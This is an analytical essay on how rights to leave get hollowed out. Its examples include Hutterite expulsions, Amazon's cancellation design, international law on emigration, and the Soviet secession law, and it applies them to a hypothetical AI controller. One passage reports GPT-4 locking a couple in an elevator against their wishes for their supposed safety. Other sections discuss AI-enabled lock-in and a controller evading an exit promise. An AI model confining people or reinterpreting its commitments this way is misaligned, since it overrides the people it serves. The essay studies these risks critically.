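There is a good case for the majority. The men had agreed to the rule, and it applied whether it helped or hurt them. In a later income tax case, the Canadian judge Thurlow applied *Hofer v. Hofer* and held that colony members had no right to the farm's profits, individually or collectively. They were entitled only to their subsistence, so the government could tax them only on its value. A colony would deserve much less sympathy if it treated its members as owners for some purposes but not others. The men who stayed also had an interest in keeping their farm. If everyone who left could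 demand a full share, a few departures might force the colony to sell its land.

But at least as a matter of fairness, the court could have awarded something between a full share and nothing. Suppose a colony has 60 members and $3 million in assets. A full share is $50,000, so twelve departures would take $600,000, a fifth of its assets. If each leaver received $5,000 to start again, the twelve departures would take $60,000, or 2%. Such a payment fits Rouméas's idea of a fair division well, because it recognizes years of work without treating the colony as a company that its members may break up.

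Hutterites have themselves divided communal property. A later schism split the Manitoba colonies into two camps of nearly equal size, and their leaders eventually agreed to divide the assets of the disputed colonies in proportion to each camp's membership, which ended most of the lawsuits. This agreement gives only limited support to an individual leaver's claim to a share, because both camps meant to go on living communally and neither was asking to turn common property into private savings.

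Esau's second case, from Lakeside Colony, is closer to hollowing. In 1992 the Supreme Court canceled the expulsion of several Hutterites because they had not received adequate notice that a members' meeting would consider it. The colony gave proper notice and expelled them again. A Manitoba court upheld the second expulsion, and the men had no claim to any share of the colony's assets, though they had lived there all their lives. Notice and a fair hearing are worth having, but they could not prevent a loss caused by the property rules.

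The men in both cases had not asked to go, so neither case concerned a penalty for choosing to leave. This makes the cases more useful as a warning, because the men's loss followed from the colonies' general rule that nobody owned anything, not from a special rule for leavers. A controller could likewise provide everything its residents need and abolish private property because it no longer serves a purpose. Many residents would be pleased, and only those who tried to leave would discover that they had no money for a ship. The controller could truthfully answer that it had taken nothing from them.

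### Six clicks

Some barriers to leaving consist only of the time, attention and irritation involved. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon over its Prime subscription. According to its complaint, customers could join with one or two clicks, but to cancel online they had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was Iliad, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The company simplified the process in April 2023, shortly before the lawsuit.

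Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into the trial, for $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. It admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to give customers an easy way to cancel, using the same method they had used to join. The sum doesn't reflect only the harm done by the cancellation pages, because the case also concerned people whom Amazon had allegedly signed up without their consent.

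In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how well such designs work. A dark pattern is an interface that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make. Luguri and Strahilevitz told nearly 2,000 American adults that they had been enrolled in a paid data protection plan, which they could decline. When the screen simply let people accept or decline, 11.3% kept the plan. A mild version recommended accepting, hid the refusal behind "other options", and made people who tried to refuse confirm that they did not want to protect their data, and 25.8% kept the plan. An aggressive version added screens of information that people could not skip for several seconds and a confusing final question, and 41.9% kept it.

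Making the plan three times as expensive had no significant effect. The aggressive version made people angry, while the mild one more than doubled acceptance without a noticeable backlash. A controller with these results would choose the mild version, much as a companion app would learn which emotional appeals cause the least resentment when a user says goodbye.

The results do not fit the model of Ruth's choice well. In the model, a few extra clicks reduce her gain from leaving, which is 5, by perhaps 0.01, so they should never change her mind. In the experiment they changed what many people did, presumably because people do not calculate at every screen. If one person in ten gives up at each of six pages, only 53% reach the end (0.9^6). However, the participants were refusing an unfamiliar product they had never asked for. Someone who has wanted for years to leave a digital world is likely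 to be more persistent, and if she gives up one evening she can usually try again the next.

Governments have tried to require that leaving be as easy as joining. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to apply, because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. A 2010 US statute, which the agency used against Amazon, still requires online sellers to give customers a simple way to stop recurring charges. Germany has required a cancellation button for most online subscriptions since 2022. An EU directive that applies from June 2026 requires a similar button for withdrawing from an online contract during the short period when consumers may change their minds.

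Such a rule would transfer badly to the exit clause. People born under a controller never joined it, so there is no joining process for the exit to match. The rule would also be dangerous if applied to requests to die. A single click is right when a mistake costs someone a month's subscription, but time and contact with other people protect someone who may be in a passing crisis, provided that the controller announces the length of the process in advance and the process actually ends.

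### The right to leave without a right to enter

Ruth may pay every cost of leaving and still find that nobody will take her. International law has the same gap. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights says that everyone "shall be free to leave any country, including his own", but the Covenant gives people no general right to enter a country other than their own.

The Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, explained the article in its General Comment 27 (1999). It said that the freedom to leave does not depend on a person's purpose or on how long she means to stay away. A state must also normally issue the passport she needs, since without one she may be unable to travel. The Committee then named practices by which states make leaving difficult:

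- giving applicants no access to the responsible authorities, or no information about the requirements
- making people apply for special forms before they can obtain the real application forms
- demanding supporting statements from employers or relatives
- demanding an exact description of the route
- charging fees for passports that far exceed the cost of issuing them
- delaying travel documents unreasonably
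- preventing members of a family from traveling together
- requiring a deposit for the person's return, or a return ticket
- requiring an invitation from the destination state or from people who live there
- harassing applicants, for example through intimidation, arrest, loss of their jobs or expulsion of their children from school
- refusing a passport because the applicant supposedly harms the country's good name

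A controller that did any of these things could say that it had never forbidden anyone to leave. The Committee anticipated that defense in general terms when it warned that restrictions must not impair the essence of the right or reverse the relation between the rule and its exceptions. Apart from harassment, each practice on the list is ordinary enough that it could have begun as a clerk's reasonable precaution.

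The state a person is leaving carries out most of these practices, but other states can stop her too. The Committee was concerned about fines on airlines and shipping companies that carry passengers without the right papers, because a company that fears a fine will refuse to let people board. *Exit Denied* (McDonnell, 2026) argues that the European Union and its member states deny millions of people their right to leave through such fines, visa policy, interceptions and cooperation agreements with other states. Critics could reply that a state which refuses a visa is only declining to admit someone, but that is less convincing when the state's ships or partners stop her before she has left.

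A controller could copy this arrangement by opening its own gates and paying the neighboring settlements to turn Ruth away, or by offering them cheap energy if they return its former residents. Her exit papers would still be in order. In the model, this would lower O without changing C, and because the controller did it to keep her, it would have hindered her through someone else. If the settlements refused her for their own reasons, perhaps because they feared the controller was using her as a spy, she would be just as stuck, but the controller would not have broken a promise.

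It could also say that she doesn't need another place to live, because its own territory is so large and varied. Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, gives a good reason to reject this. He imagines that Canada justly annexes the United States and then bans emigration. Canadians could now move around a far larger area. If the right to leave protected only freedom of movement, the ban would be less bad than the same ban in a smaller Canada, yet in one respect it seems no less objectionable. Sharp concludes that people have a special interest in being able to leave their own state, beyond their interest in the options they would find elsewhere.

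Sharp also considers the view that people need a right to leave mainly to protect their basic rights. On that view alone, Norway could forbid its citizens to emigrate, because their rights are safe at home. A benevolent controller could use the same reasoning to keep everyone. Sharp accepts that basic rights and freedom of movement both support a right to leave, but he adds an argument from equality. People who are ruled on unequal terms have a complaint about the inequality, and a real chance to leave reduces it by giving them a way out. He argues that this also supports a distinctive right to immigrate, since people who leave need somewhere to go. Few relations could be as unequal as Ruth's with a controller that is stronger than everyone it governs, so his argument applies to her even if she is comfortable and her domain covers a thousand planets.

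### When everywhere belongs to the controller

John Locke assumed that people who disliked their government could find empty land. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) he wrote that someone who had given only tacit consent to a government, and gave up his property there, was free to join another commonwealth or start a new one in any part of the world that was "free and unpossessed". Very little such land remains on Earth, and although there is an enormous amount in space, a controller may reach it before the people who want to leave.

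*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) examines whether an institution could hold on to power for millions of years or more. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. An institution with enough loyal AGI systems would not need the population's cooperation, because the systems could run its economy, army and administration. The systems could also outnumber the population, so the institution could watch people as closely as it needed to.

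Such an institution would need to control military power and perhaps the spread of some ideas. It might also need to stop unauthorized space travel, since people who got beyond its reach could build their own civilization and eventually threaten it. If the institution were bound by the model clause, banning ships from leaving would openly breach it. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that the danger would probably disappear if the institution had already sent out its own settlers and controlled all the accessible resources in space. It would then have no reason to stop anyone from leaving, since they would still be within its reach wherever they went.

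A head start may be enough to close off destinations. If Ruth's ship is as fast as the controller's ships and leaves a hundred years later, it will reach every destination a hundred years after them. Even if her ship travels at 99% of the speed of light and the controller's travel at 90%, she would overtake them only after about 990 light-years, and only if the controller never sent faster ships.

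For Ruth this would be worse than a ban. A controller can lift a ban quickly, but to restore what she has lost it would have to vacate inhabited worlds. The controller would also be harder to blame, because it took no one's home and may have settled the galaxy for energy or to make room for its residents, with no thought of those who wanted to leave. But if it later told Ruth that there was no outside to go to, it would be using a situation it had created as an excuse, when it could have left some places empty while giving up little.

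*AGI and Lock-in* mainly addresses what would be feasible. It assumes that an institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and that people eventually learn to build AI systems that stay loyal to chosen goals. If several powers share space, Ruth may have many places to go. Alien civilizations could also be an exception. Lasting power also doesn't require closed borders, because an institution could keep almost any goal stable. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution that prevents revolutions could still let people change it by voting. It could likewise preserve a place for those who want to live without it.

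### A galaxy without advanced AI

*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* proposes such a place. "Fooming" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself. The writer thinks people should not start this process, but asks anyone who does to make sure that every living human can choose to move to a galaxy without AGI, except for the AI needed to enforce the ban. People who chose to go would wake on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible, and nothing from the rest of the universe could affect them. Nobody outside would intervene, even if the inhabitants built a tyranny or were about to destroy themselves.

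The proposal addresses several of the problems in this story. It provides a destination as well as permission to leave. It sets the baseline at life before AGI, so the controller can't let conditions there decay and call the result normal. It also tries to protect the choice by forbidding manipulation, undoing past manipulation as far as possible and, ideally, asking the person as she was before AGI existed.

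A controller with access to the whole reachable universe could easily give people who leave somewhere to go, and would find it hard to justify refusing on grounds of scarcity. By one estimate, there are about ten reachable galaxies for each person alive. The same source suggests that a good outcome would give everyone control of at least a thousandth of an equal share, in which case a hundred people could pool their shares and have one galaxy (100 × 10 ÷ 1,000).

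The writer nevertheless expects that an AI improving itself in this way would not preserve the option, even if its makers tried to make it do so. The writer puts the chance of a good outcome of this kind below 1%. The proposal is partly meant to make people ask whether an AI they would trust with everything could be trusted to leave one galaxy alone for trillions of years. The writer also concedes that an AI able to keep such a promise would probably offer people something better. A commenter worries that humanity would split up into countless galaxies according to how much AI each person could tolerate. The commenter would prefer arrangements that shield people from AI without separating them from everyone else.

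Several details would let a controller follow the wording of a right to exit while defeating its purpose. One variant lets each person branch into two copies, with one moving to the new galaxy and one staying behind. That may suit someone curious about both lives, but if someone wants to be out of the controller's reach, the copy that stays gains nothing and remembers asking to go. The journey is also risky. The writer suggests that travelers might have to sleep for a very long time before their galaxy is ready, and they would depend entirely on the controller to wake them.

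People who left the controller's society would still live under an AI that could overrule them. To enforce the ban on AGI, it would have to decide what counts as AGI, including whether people may slowly add artificial parts to their own minds. The writer accepts that it would probably have to remain more capable than the inhabitants forever. If it interpreted the ban broadly, it could stop them from building computers or ships.

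Their children would be in a harder position. The proposal gives the choice to people alive now and recommends that those in the galaxy should probably be unable to see what happens elsewhere. Someone born there would not have chosen it, could not compare it with anywhere else and could not leave. Ruth could exercise her own right to exit only by settling somewhere her grandchildren could never leave.

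## How separate hurdles combine: the Soviet secession law of 1990

A controller can keep people in with many small obstacles instead of one large one. Each can have a decent reason behind it, and few people will clear them all. The Soviet Union adopted such a procedure in 1990 for republics that wanted to leave. It applied to whole populations rather than individuals, but its text survives, along with the results of several votes that show how its rules would have worked.

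Article 72 of the Soviet constitution promised each of the Union's fifteen republics a "right of free secession" and attached no conditions. Lithuania declared independence on March 11, 1990. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Law Still Applies, Restive Lithuania Told*, the Congress of People's Deputies, the highest Soviet legislature, responded with a resolution that confirmed every republic's right to secede but ruled Lithuania's decisions invalid until a law on the procedure existed. Lithuania therefore had to wait for the state it was leaving to write the rules. The Roanoke Times reported in *Moscow Meets Lithuanians, Passes Secession Law* (1990) that the Soviet parliament passed the law on April 3, the day a Lithuanian delegation held talks in Moscow.

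### The route out of the Union

The translation in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Law on Secession from the USSR* sets out these steps:

| Step | What the law required | A fair reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a vote | The republic's parliament calls a referendum, on its own initiative or after a petition from a tenth of the voters, and holds it six to nine months later | People need time to think |
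| Winning it | Two-thirds of all resident citizens with the right to vote say yes | So large a change needs broad support |
| Separate votes | Autonomous areas vote separately and may stay in the Union; officials also record separately the result in any district where an ethnic group forms the majority | A majority should not carry a minority out against its will |
| Checking the vote | The Soviet parliament decides whether the referendum was lawful, and orders a repeat within three months if it was not | Somebody has to guard against fraud |
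| Consulting the others | The other republics and autonomous areas study what the departure would mean for them | They have interests at stake |
| Transition | The Congress sets a period of up to five years, during which Soviet law stays in force | A sudden break could cause chaos |
| Settling accounts | The parties resolve ten groups of questions, and the republic pays for people who resettle elsewhere | They share debts, property and borders |
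| Second vote | In the last year the republic may vote again, and must do so if a tenth of the voters demand it; two-thirds must again say yes | People may have changed their minds |
| Final decision | The Congress in Moscow confirms that the process is complete | Somebody has to certify the result |

If the first vote failed, the republic had to wait at least ten years before holding another, which would spare people constant campaigning.

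A lawmaker could have defended any of these rules in good faith, but under them a republic nearly always stayed in the Union if something went wrong or nobody acted. People who didn't vote counted against leaving. Secession took effect only when the Congress adopted its final decision. Voters could reverse a decision to leave within five years, but after a failed referendum the republic had to wait ten years to hold another.

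### Counting the people who stay at home

The law required a yes vote from two-thirds of everyone entitled to vote, so staying at home had the same effect as voting no, whereas in many referendums it has no effect on the result. If turnout is t, the share of those voting who must say yes is (2/3) ÷ t.

| Turnout | Share of those voting who must say yes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 74.1% |
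| 80% | 83.3% |
| 70% | 95.2% |
| Below 66.7% | Secession is impossible |

This was easy to miss because the Roanoke Times reported the requirement as two-thirds "of the voters", which sounds like two-thirds of the people who turn up.

In February and March 1991, the three Baltic republics held their own independence votes outside the Soviet procedure. All three produced large majorities, but only one would have met the law's threshold.

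| Republic | Turnout | Yes, among valid votes | Yes, among all registered voters | Two-thirds reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 84.7% | 93.2% | 76.5% | Yes |
| Latvia | 87.6% | 74.9% | 64.5% | No |
| Estonia | 82.9% | 78.4% | 64.5% | No |

Supporters of independence in Estonia won by more than three to one, but under the Soviet law they would have fallen about 25,000 votes short and had to wait until 2001 to try again. Latvia would have fallen short by about 41,000. Lithuania would have passed the first vote, but a second vote would have canceled that result if 13% of the yes voters had stayed home. The comparison is rough, because the Soviet procedure might have used different voter lists and some people might have voted differently under it.

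Keeping the Union together required much less support than leaving it. In March 1991 the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, held a referendum across the Union on preserving it as a "renewed federation". The result was valid if half the electorate voted, and a bare majority of the votes was enough. The Helsinki Commission, a US government body that monitors human rights in Europe, pointed out in *Referendum in the Soviet Union* (1991) that 26% of registered voters could therefore decide to keep the Union. Gorbachev added that a republic that voted no would still have to follow the secession law if it wanted to leave.

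A high threshold isn't always a trick. Montenegro's 2006 referendum on leaving its union with Serbia required 55% of valid votes to be in favor, and 55.5% were. The requirement was controversial, but a determined majority could meet it. The votes in favor came from only 47.6% of the electorate, so the Soviet rule would have kept Montenegro in the union.

### Ten groups of questions

A republic that won its vote then had up to five years to settle ten groups of questions. They included state-owned factories, banking, foreign loans, contracts between businesses, land that had not belonged to the republic when it joined, and the care of monuments and burial sites. The tenth group covered any "other questions requiring mutual settlement".

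Suppose each group had a 90% chance of settlement, and settling one did not affect the odds for the others. The chance of settling all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For a 90% chance of settling all ten, each group would need about a 99% chance.

In real negotiations, the outcomes on different questions are linked. Two governments that trust each other will probably settle most questions, and if the same goodwill decided every one, the chance of settling all of them might be close to 90%. But a government that wants to prevent a departure needs to block agreement on only one question, and it can choose the hardest. Such a government could also add new questions to the tenth group, which had no fixed contents.

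The other steps reduce the chance further. With invented figures, a republic might fare as follows:

| Hurdle | Chance of clearing it | Chance of having come this far |
|---|---|---|
| First vote | 70% | 70% |
| Moscow accepts the vote as lawful | 90% | 63% |
| Ten groups of questions, at 90% each | 35% | 22% |
| Second vote | 80% | 18% |
| Final decision in Moscow | 90% | 16% |

If we count the ten groups separately, the republic has at least a 70% chance of clearing each hurdle but less than a one-in-six chance of leaving. An inspector who examined each hurdle alone might approve them all.

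### An Estonian consul's criticism

Treiman (1990), in *The Soviet Secession Law Is a Sham*, attacked the law three months after it passed. He was a California lawyer and an honorary consul for Estonia, so he was not neutral, but readers can check most of his points against the text. He argued that the law violated Article 72 because the constitution gave an unqualified right to secede and the law added conditions that Moscow would judge.

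The law left Moscow room to change a republic's electorate by moving soldiers. It gave a vote to Soviet citizens "permanently resident" in the republic but did not define the phrase. Treiman concluded from Soviet election law that it covered troops stationed there when secession came up, along with their families. He cited reports of about 150,000 troops in Estonia, which had about 1.14 million registered voters in 1991. If the voter lists didn't already include the troops, adding them would raise the number of yes votes required by 100,000, even if no soldier voted. The troop numbers were unofficial, however, and a court might have read "permanently resident" more narrowly.

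Treiman also noticed that the Soviet parliament could order repeat votes without limit if it kept finding violations. Voters who got tired of this and stopped taking part would in effect be voting against secession. Since Soviet law stayed in force during the transition, Moscow could also rewrite the procedure while a republic was going through it. Districts that had voted to stay could remain Soviet even if their republic left, and Treiman pictured the Baltic states as a Swiss cheese, with some of their main cities as the Soviet holes.

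He is less convincing on two details. He described the officials Moscow would send as judges biased against secession, but the law made them observers. The Soviet parliament's power to rule on whether a vote was valid is better evidence for his complaint. He also wrote that the whole process would end if a single question remained open, which the law doesn't say. At the end of the transition, the Soviet parliament had to convene the Congress. A republic could have argued that the Congress then had to release it, but the Congress would have decided whether to accept that argument.

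### Why a union might need such rules

When a republic secedes, everyone in it leaves the union, including those who voted no. Gorbachev warned that a breakup would be disastrous for the 75 million people who lived outside their home republics. The Helsinki Commission observed that the official figure had been 60 million not long before and had risen as the crisis grew. These people had reason to worry about their homes, pensions and citizenship, and the law addressed some of these concerns. It let them choose their citizenship and where to live, and it required the new state to guarantee their rights without discrimination.

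Other provisions dealt with ordinary matters that must be settled in any separation, and they were not traps. The fuller translation in Karabakh Facts' *Concerning the Procedure of Secession of a Soviet Republic from the USSR* includes articles on where prisoners would serve the rest of their sentences and who would take over criminal investigations.

Some people also wanted to use the separate votes for minorities. Nagorno-Karabakh was an autonomous region inside Azerbaijan with a mostly Armenian population. The Armenian Mirror-Spectator (2025), a newspaper sympathetic to those Armenians, cites the law as giving autonomous regions the right to decide their own status if the republic around them left the Union. By September 1991 the conflict over the region had killed more than 800 people. An agreed way for such regions to choose would have been very valuable, but the conflict began before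 the law existed, and the law did not stop it.

A later Russian defense of the law, Literaturnaya Gazeta's *Многие забыли об этом уникальном юридическом документе* ("Many have forgotten this unique legal document"), claims that republics could have avoided bloodshed by following it, but concedes that its rules would have made a "divorce" practically impossible. That may have been an advantage for someone who wanted to preserve the Union, but it is hard to reconcile with a right of free secession.

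The defense is stronger for the rules on how a republic could leave than for those that let Moscow decide whether it left. Minorities need protection and debts need to be paid, but neither aim requires the Union to have the final say. Moscow also could not assume that minorities in the Baltic states wanted to stay. The Helsinki Commission, whose staff observed the voting in Estonia and Latvia, estimated that about half of the non-Baltic population there supported independence.

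The reasons for these hurdles apply poorly when one person leaves. If Ruth moves to another settlement, she doesn't turn her neighbors into citizens of a new state, so there is no reason to require a two-thirds vote. She may still have debts to settle or children to provide for, and a controller could use those obligations to justify a long procedure.

### What the republics did

The Baltic republics refused to use the law. They held that the Soviet Union had annexed them by force in 1940, so they had never validly joined it and could not secede from it. The Supreme Council of the Republic of Lithuania declared in its *Act No. I-12 of 1990 on the Re-Establishment of the State* (1990) that no other country's constitution was valid on Lithuanian territory. Applying for permission to leave would have weakened the Baltic governments' case, which is partly why Lithuania called its 1991 vote a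 "public opinion poll".

The Baltic governments were still willing to negotiate. After Moscow imposed an economic blockade on Lithuania, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Lithuanian parliament had offered in June 1990 to freeze its declaration of independence for 100 days if the blockade ended and talks began. The Soviet Union recognized all three Baltic states in early September 1991, after a failed coup against Gorbachev in August, although none of them had gone through the secession law's procedure.

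Armenia took a different course, and people at the time credited it with obeying the law. On the eve of its referendum, the Los Angeles Times' *Lawyer Plans ‘Write-in’ on Today’s Ballot for Armenian Independence* (1991) described Armenia as alone in seeking independence "in full compliance with Soviet law". The Helsinki Commission's *The Armenian Referendum on Independence* (1991) also called it the only republic complying with the secession law.

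Armenia followed the law's procedure for the vote but skipped the rest. Its parliament decided in March 1991 to hold a referendum and held it on September 21, within the required six to nine months. Turnout was 95%, and 99.5% of valid votes were in favor, or about 94% of the whole electorate. Parliament declared independence two days later, although the law required a transition under Soviet rule and a final decision in Moscow. Country Studies, a Library of Congress series, says that literal compliance would have taken another five years and that Armenia declared full independence "in disregard of" the constitutional restraints. The Los Angeles Times' *Armenians Vote to Leave Soviet Union* (1991) reported that Armenia's president, Levon Ter-Petrosyan, was ready to negotiate with Moscow, but only on behalf of a sovereign state.

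Choosing the legal route had not protected Armenia either. In May 1991, after Armenia announced its referendum, Moscow sent in paratroopers without telling the Armenian government.

No republic completed the secession procedure before the Soviet Union ceased to exist on December 26, 1991, less than 21 months after it adopted the law.

### If the Union had lasted

No republic completed a secession under the law, but this is little evidence of how the law would have worked, because the Union collapsed so soon. A republic that began in April 1990 and used the full five-year transition would have needed until at least late 1995. Moscow might eventually have confirmed a departure, especially if it had grown tired of governing people who wanted to leave, but nobody can tell from the law's text how the Congress would have voted.

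People cannot always get around a hollow procedure as the Soviet republics did. The republics had elected parliaments, could organize their own votes and could appeal to foreign governments, while the central government was losing control. In April 1991, the Helsinki Commission judged that they could counter almost any tactic Moscow might use, short of force. Someone in a digital world has none of these advantages, and a controller stronger than everyone it governs may never lose control.

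A controller that lasts would at least give people more attempts. Suppose Ruth had the same 16% chance of success each time she applied, and could apply again ten years after each failure. On average she would need about six attempts and spend a little over fifty years waiting between them, which she might endure because she doesn't age. But this assumes that the attempts are independent. If a controller that wants to keep her makes the final decision, her hundredth application will fail for the same reason as her first, and by then the controller will have had about a thousand years to change the rules.

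## Safeguards that protect the purpose of the right

Ruth's hundredth application would fail because the controller that wants to keep her also decides whether she may leave. Governments, too, often interpret the rights they have promised, and courts have developed tests of whether a government has honored those rights.

### Rights that are practical and effective

Johanna Airey, who lived in Cork, wanted to leave her husband, whom a court had convicted of assaulting her. Ireland's constitution forbade divorce, but the High Court could grant a judicial separation, which released spouses from the duty to live together. A contested case cost £800 to £1,200, or 20 to 30 weeks of her December 1978 wage, and Ireland offered no legal aid in civil cases. She could not find a solicitor who would act for her.

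*Airey v. Ireland* (European Court of Human Rights, 1979) sets out the Irish government's defense, which a controller could borrow with few changes. The government argued that Airey had nothing to gain from a separation and was free to go to the High Court without a lawyer. It added that the state had put no obstacle in her way, because her difficulty came from her own circumstances.

The judges rejected all of this. They reasoned that Irish law offered the remedy to anyone who met its conditions, so Mrs. Airey could decide for herself whether to seek it. They wrote that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees rights that are "practical and effective", not "theoretical or illusory". To succeed without a lawyer, she would have had to prove cruelty, examine witnesses and argue complicated points of law in a dispute with her own husband, and they thought it very unlikely that she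 could do this effectively. They also held that a practical obstacle can breach the Convention just as a legal ban can, and that a state must sometimes act to make a right usable. They found, by five votes to two, that Ireland had denied her effective access to a court.

Judge O'Donoghue dissented, pointing out that nothing barred Mrs. Airey from the High Court and that there was no evidence she had ever tried to approach it. A controller could say the same about residents who never apply to leave. The majority's best answer was that in all 255 separation cases begun in Ireland between January 1972 and December 1978, the petitioner had a lawyer. If nobody managed without one, a failed attempt by Mrs. Airey would have added little proof.

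Under this test, a controller cannot read "not hinder" as "not forbid". The forty-year review would fail it even if every request for more evidence came with a reason. The test does not require removing every difficulty, and the judges let Ireland choose among legal aid, a simpler procedure and other solutions.

The judgment helped because Ireland complied. The Council of Europe's *Airey v. Ireland* reports that legal aid became available in 1980 and that women seeking separations were among those who benefited. A controller stronger than the court could ignore such a ruling. The test would still be useful if the controller wanted outsiders' approval, because the outsiders would know what to ask about. It would also help a controller that sincerely meant to keep its promise but had never checked whether people could use the right.

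### Essence, good faith and doubtful words

Some limits on exit are reasonable, so a court also needs to decide when a limit has gone too far. Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2012) requires every limit to have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. To judge proportionality, a court weighs a limit's benefits against a person's wish to leave, and a controller that offers ten thousand happy years may always win that comparison.

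Under EU law, the essence of a right cannot be weighed against other interests. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a decision that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, where the authorities could gain general access to the content of people's communications. The court held that such access violated the essence of the right to private life, so no security interest could justify it. A year earlier, it had struck down a law that made companies keep records of who contacted whom, but not of what they said. It found that this law left the essence of the right intact but was disproportionate.

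Keeping Nadia forever would surely violate the essence of her right to exit, and a three-month wait would not, but the boundary between them is hard to find. *Essence of fundamental rights to privacy and to protection of personal data* (2023) calls the notion of essence elusive, and *The Essence of Rights* (2019) describes it as "Janus-like". When France barred people convicted of serious crimes from voting in European elections, the Court of Justice held that the law left the essence of the right to vote intact because it excluded only certain people under specific conditions. A controller could exploit the uncertainty by describing each refusal in those terms until its exclusions covered nearly everyone who asked. The bargainers could prevent this by defining the essence themselves, for example as at least one route out that any competent person with a settled wish to leave can complete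 by a known date.

International law also requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice put the treaty's purpose and the parties' intentions ahead of its literal application. It also repeated an older principle that a party that illegally prevents the other from taking a step cannot then rely on the other's failure to take it. On this principle, a controller could not reject Ruth's application for lack of a form it had wrongly withheld. The Court found that Hungary and Slovakia had both broken the treaty but that it remained in force. By the same reasoning, if some residents broke a controller's rules, the controller could not cancel everyone's right to exit. But the two states then did not carry out the judgment for years, although both were far less powerful than the controller.

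Under the contract law rule of *contra proferentem*, if a term has two reasonable meanings, a court may choose the one that is worse for whoever wrote it. An insurer that writes a vague exclusion may therefore have to pay the claim, which gives insurers less reason to be vague. Similarly, a controller would gain nothing by choosing an unlikely but useful reading of the right to exit if an independent judge always adopted the rival reading.

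In an exit clause, however, ambiguities should count against whoever has the power to interpret it, regardless of who wrote it. The residents' ancestors may have written the model clause, and under a rule based on authorship, a court would then resolve its ambiguities against the people it protects. Even if ambiguities count against the controller, the controller may deny that a term is ambiguous, so someone else has to decide whether it is.

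### The purpose of leaving

All these tests depend on what the promise was for, which a controller can interpret in its own way. It can argue that people wanted an exit because they feared misery, so their real purpose was welfare, and that it now provides more welfare than any place they could go. It can then conclude that keeping Nadia honors the spirit of the clause.

An AI system has already reasoned somewhat like this in a conversation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes asking GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. An earlier passenger had mentioned a deadly epidemic and an order to stay indoors. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 decided to lock the couple in for their safety. When later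 told that some time had passed, it released them because further confinement risked doing more harm than good. GPT-4 gave the couple's wishes very little weight, though this is one exchange with an old model.

A literal reading might not have helped them, and it would not always help someone who wants to leave a controller. "At any time" can literally mean that people may file a request whenever they like. Lawyers have long argued over whether judges should follow a law's words or its purpose, but a controller can use either approach to keep people in.

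The exit clause has a narrower purpose than protecting welfare. The people who wanted it could have asked only for food, medicine and kindness, but they asked that a person's "own free decision" settle whether she leaves. This suggests that they did not want anyone else's estimate of her welfare to settle it. Similarly, the judges in Mrs. Airey's case responded to the claim that she had nothing to gain without calculating her gain, because even a poor choice of remedy was hers to make.

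One could therefore let purpose add to the protection the words give but never reduce it. "Hinder" could then cover an endless series of reasonable questions, and the controller could not cancel any of that protection by appealing to welfare. But applied strictly, this rule would oblige the crew of the ferry that became a spacecraft to open its door between planets. It would also prevent anyone from delaying a request to die made during a psychosis. The bargainers surely wanted neither result. They would do better to write the exceptions for danger and crisis into the clause, and say when each one ends, than to let the controller infer them from the clause's purpose.

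The meanings of words also change over the centuries. *Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights (Costa Rica v. Nicaragua)* discusses a 2009 judgment on an 1858 treaty that gave Costa Rica navigation rights on Nicaragua's San Juan river for purposes of commerce. The International Court of Justice presumed that parties who use generic terms in a lasting treaty intend the terms' meaning to evolve, so "commerce" could include carrying tourists. By the same reasoning, "any person" could include copies of minds, even if nobody had imagined them when the clause was written.

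Neither Costa Rica nor Nicaragua could change the meaning of a Spanish word by itself, but a controller that runs every school might be able to. If it taught three generations to call a move to another district "leaving", a court that followed current usage would find that the clause guaranteed only such a move. New meanings should therefore be allowed to widen the right but not to narrow it.

### Writing a stronger clause

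Better drafting cannot foresee every case, since all contracts are incomplete, but it can remove the easiest reinterpretations.

| Term | Stronger wording | What the controller could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Any person | Every mind that the controller governs, runs or stores, including each copy | Deny that a detailed imitation has a mind |
| At any time | The clock starts when she first tells anyone that she wants to go, and it runs to a fixed date | Persuade her to withdraw |
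| Own free decision | Her decision is free unless an independent assessor finds an impairment, from signs other than the wish | Influence what she wants before she asks |
| Leave permanently | Nobody runs, pauses or stores her mind without her consent, and the controller keeps no power over her | Hide a copy |
| Not hinder or penalize | The controller does nothing, directly or through others, to make leaving harder or life outside worse | Call its motive something else |

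Fixed definitions would stop the controller from calling Marta dead when her daughter asks about the promise and alive when she asks about the house. The controller would have to choose one definition before anyone applied and use it for every question. But a fixed definition can omit kinds of people who do not exist yet. To address this, a clause could treat any new kind of mind that asks to leave as a person until someone proves otherwise.

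A time limit can let an exit request take effect when nobody acts on it. If a panel fails to reach a decision in nine years out of ten, people who must stay until it decides wait ten years on average. They would wait at most one year if requests took effect after a year without a decision. Under the Soviet secession law, by contrast, a republic remained in the Union unless Moscow confirmed its departure.

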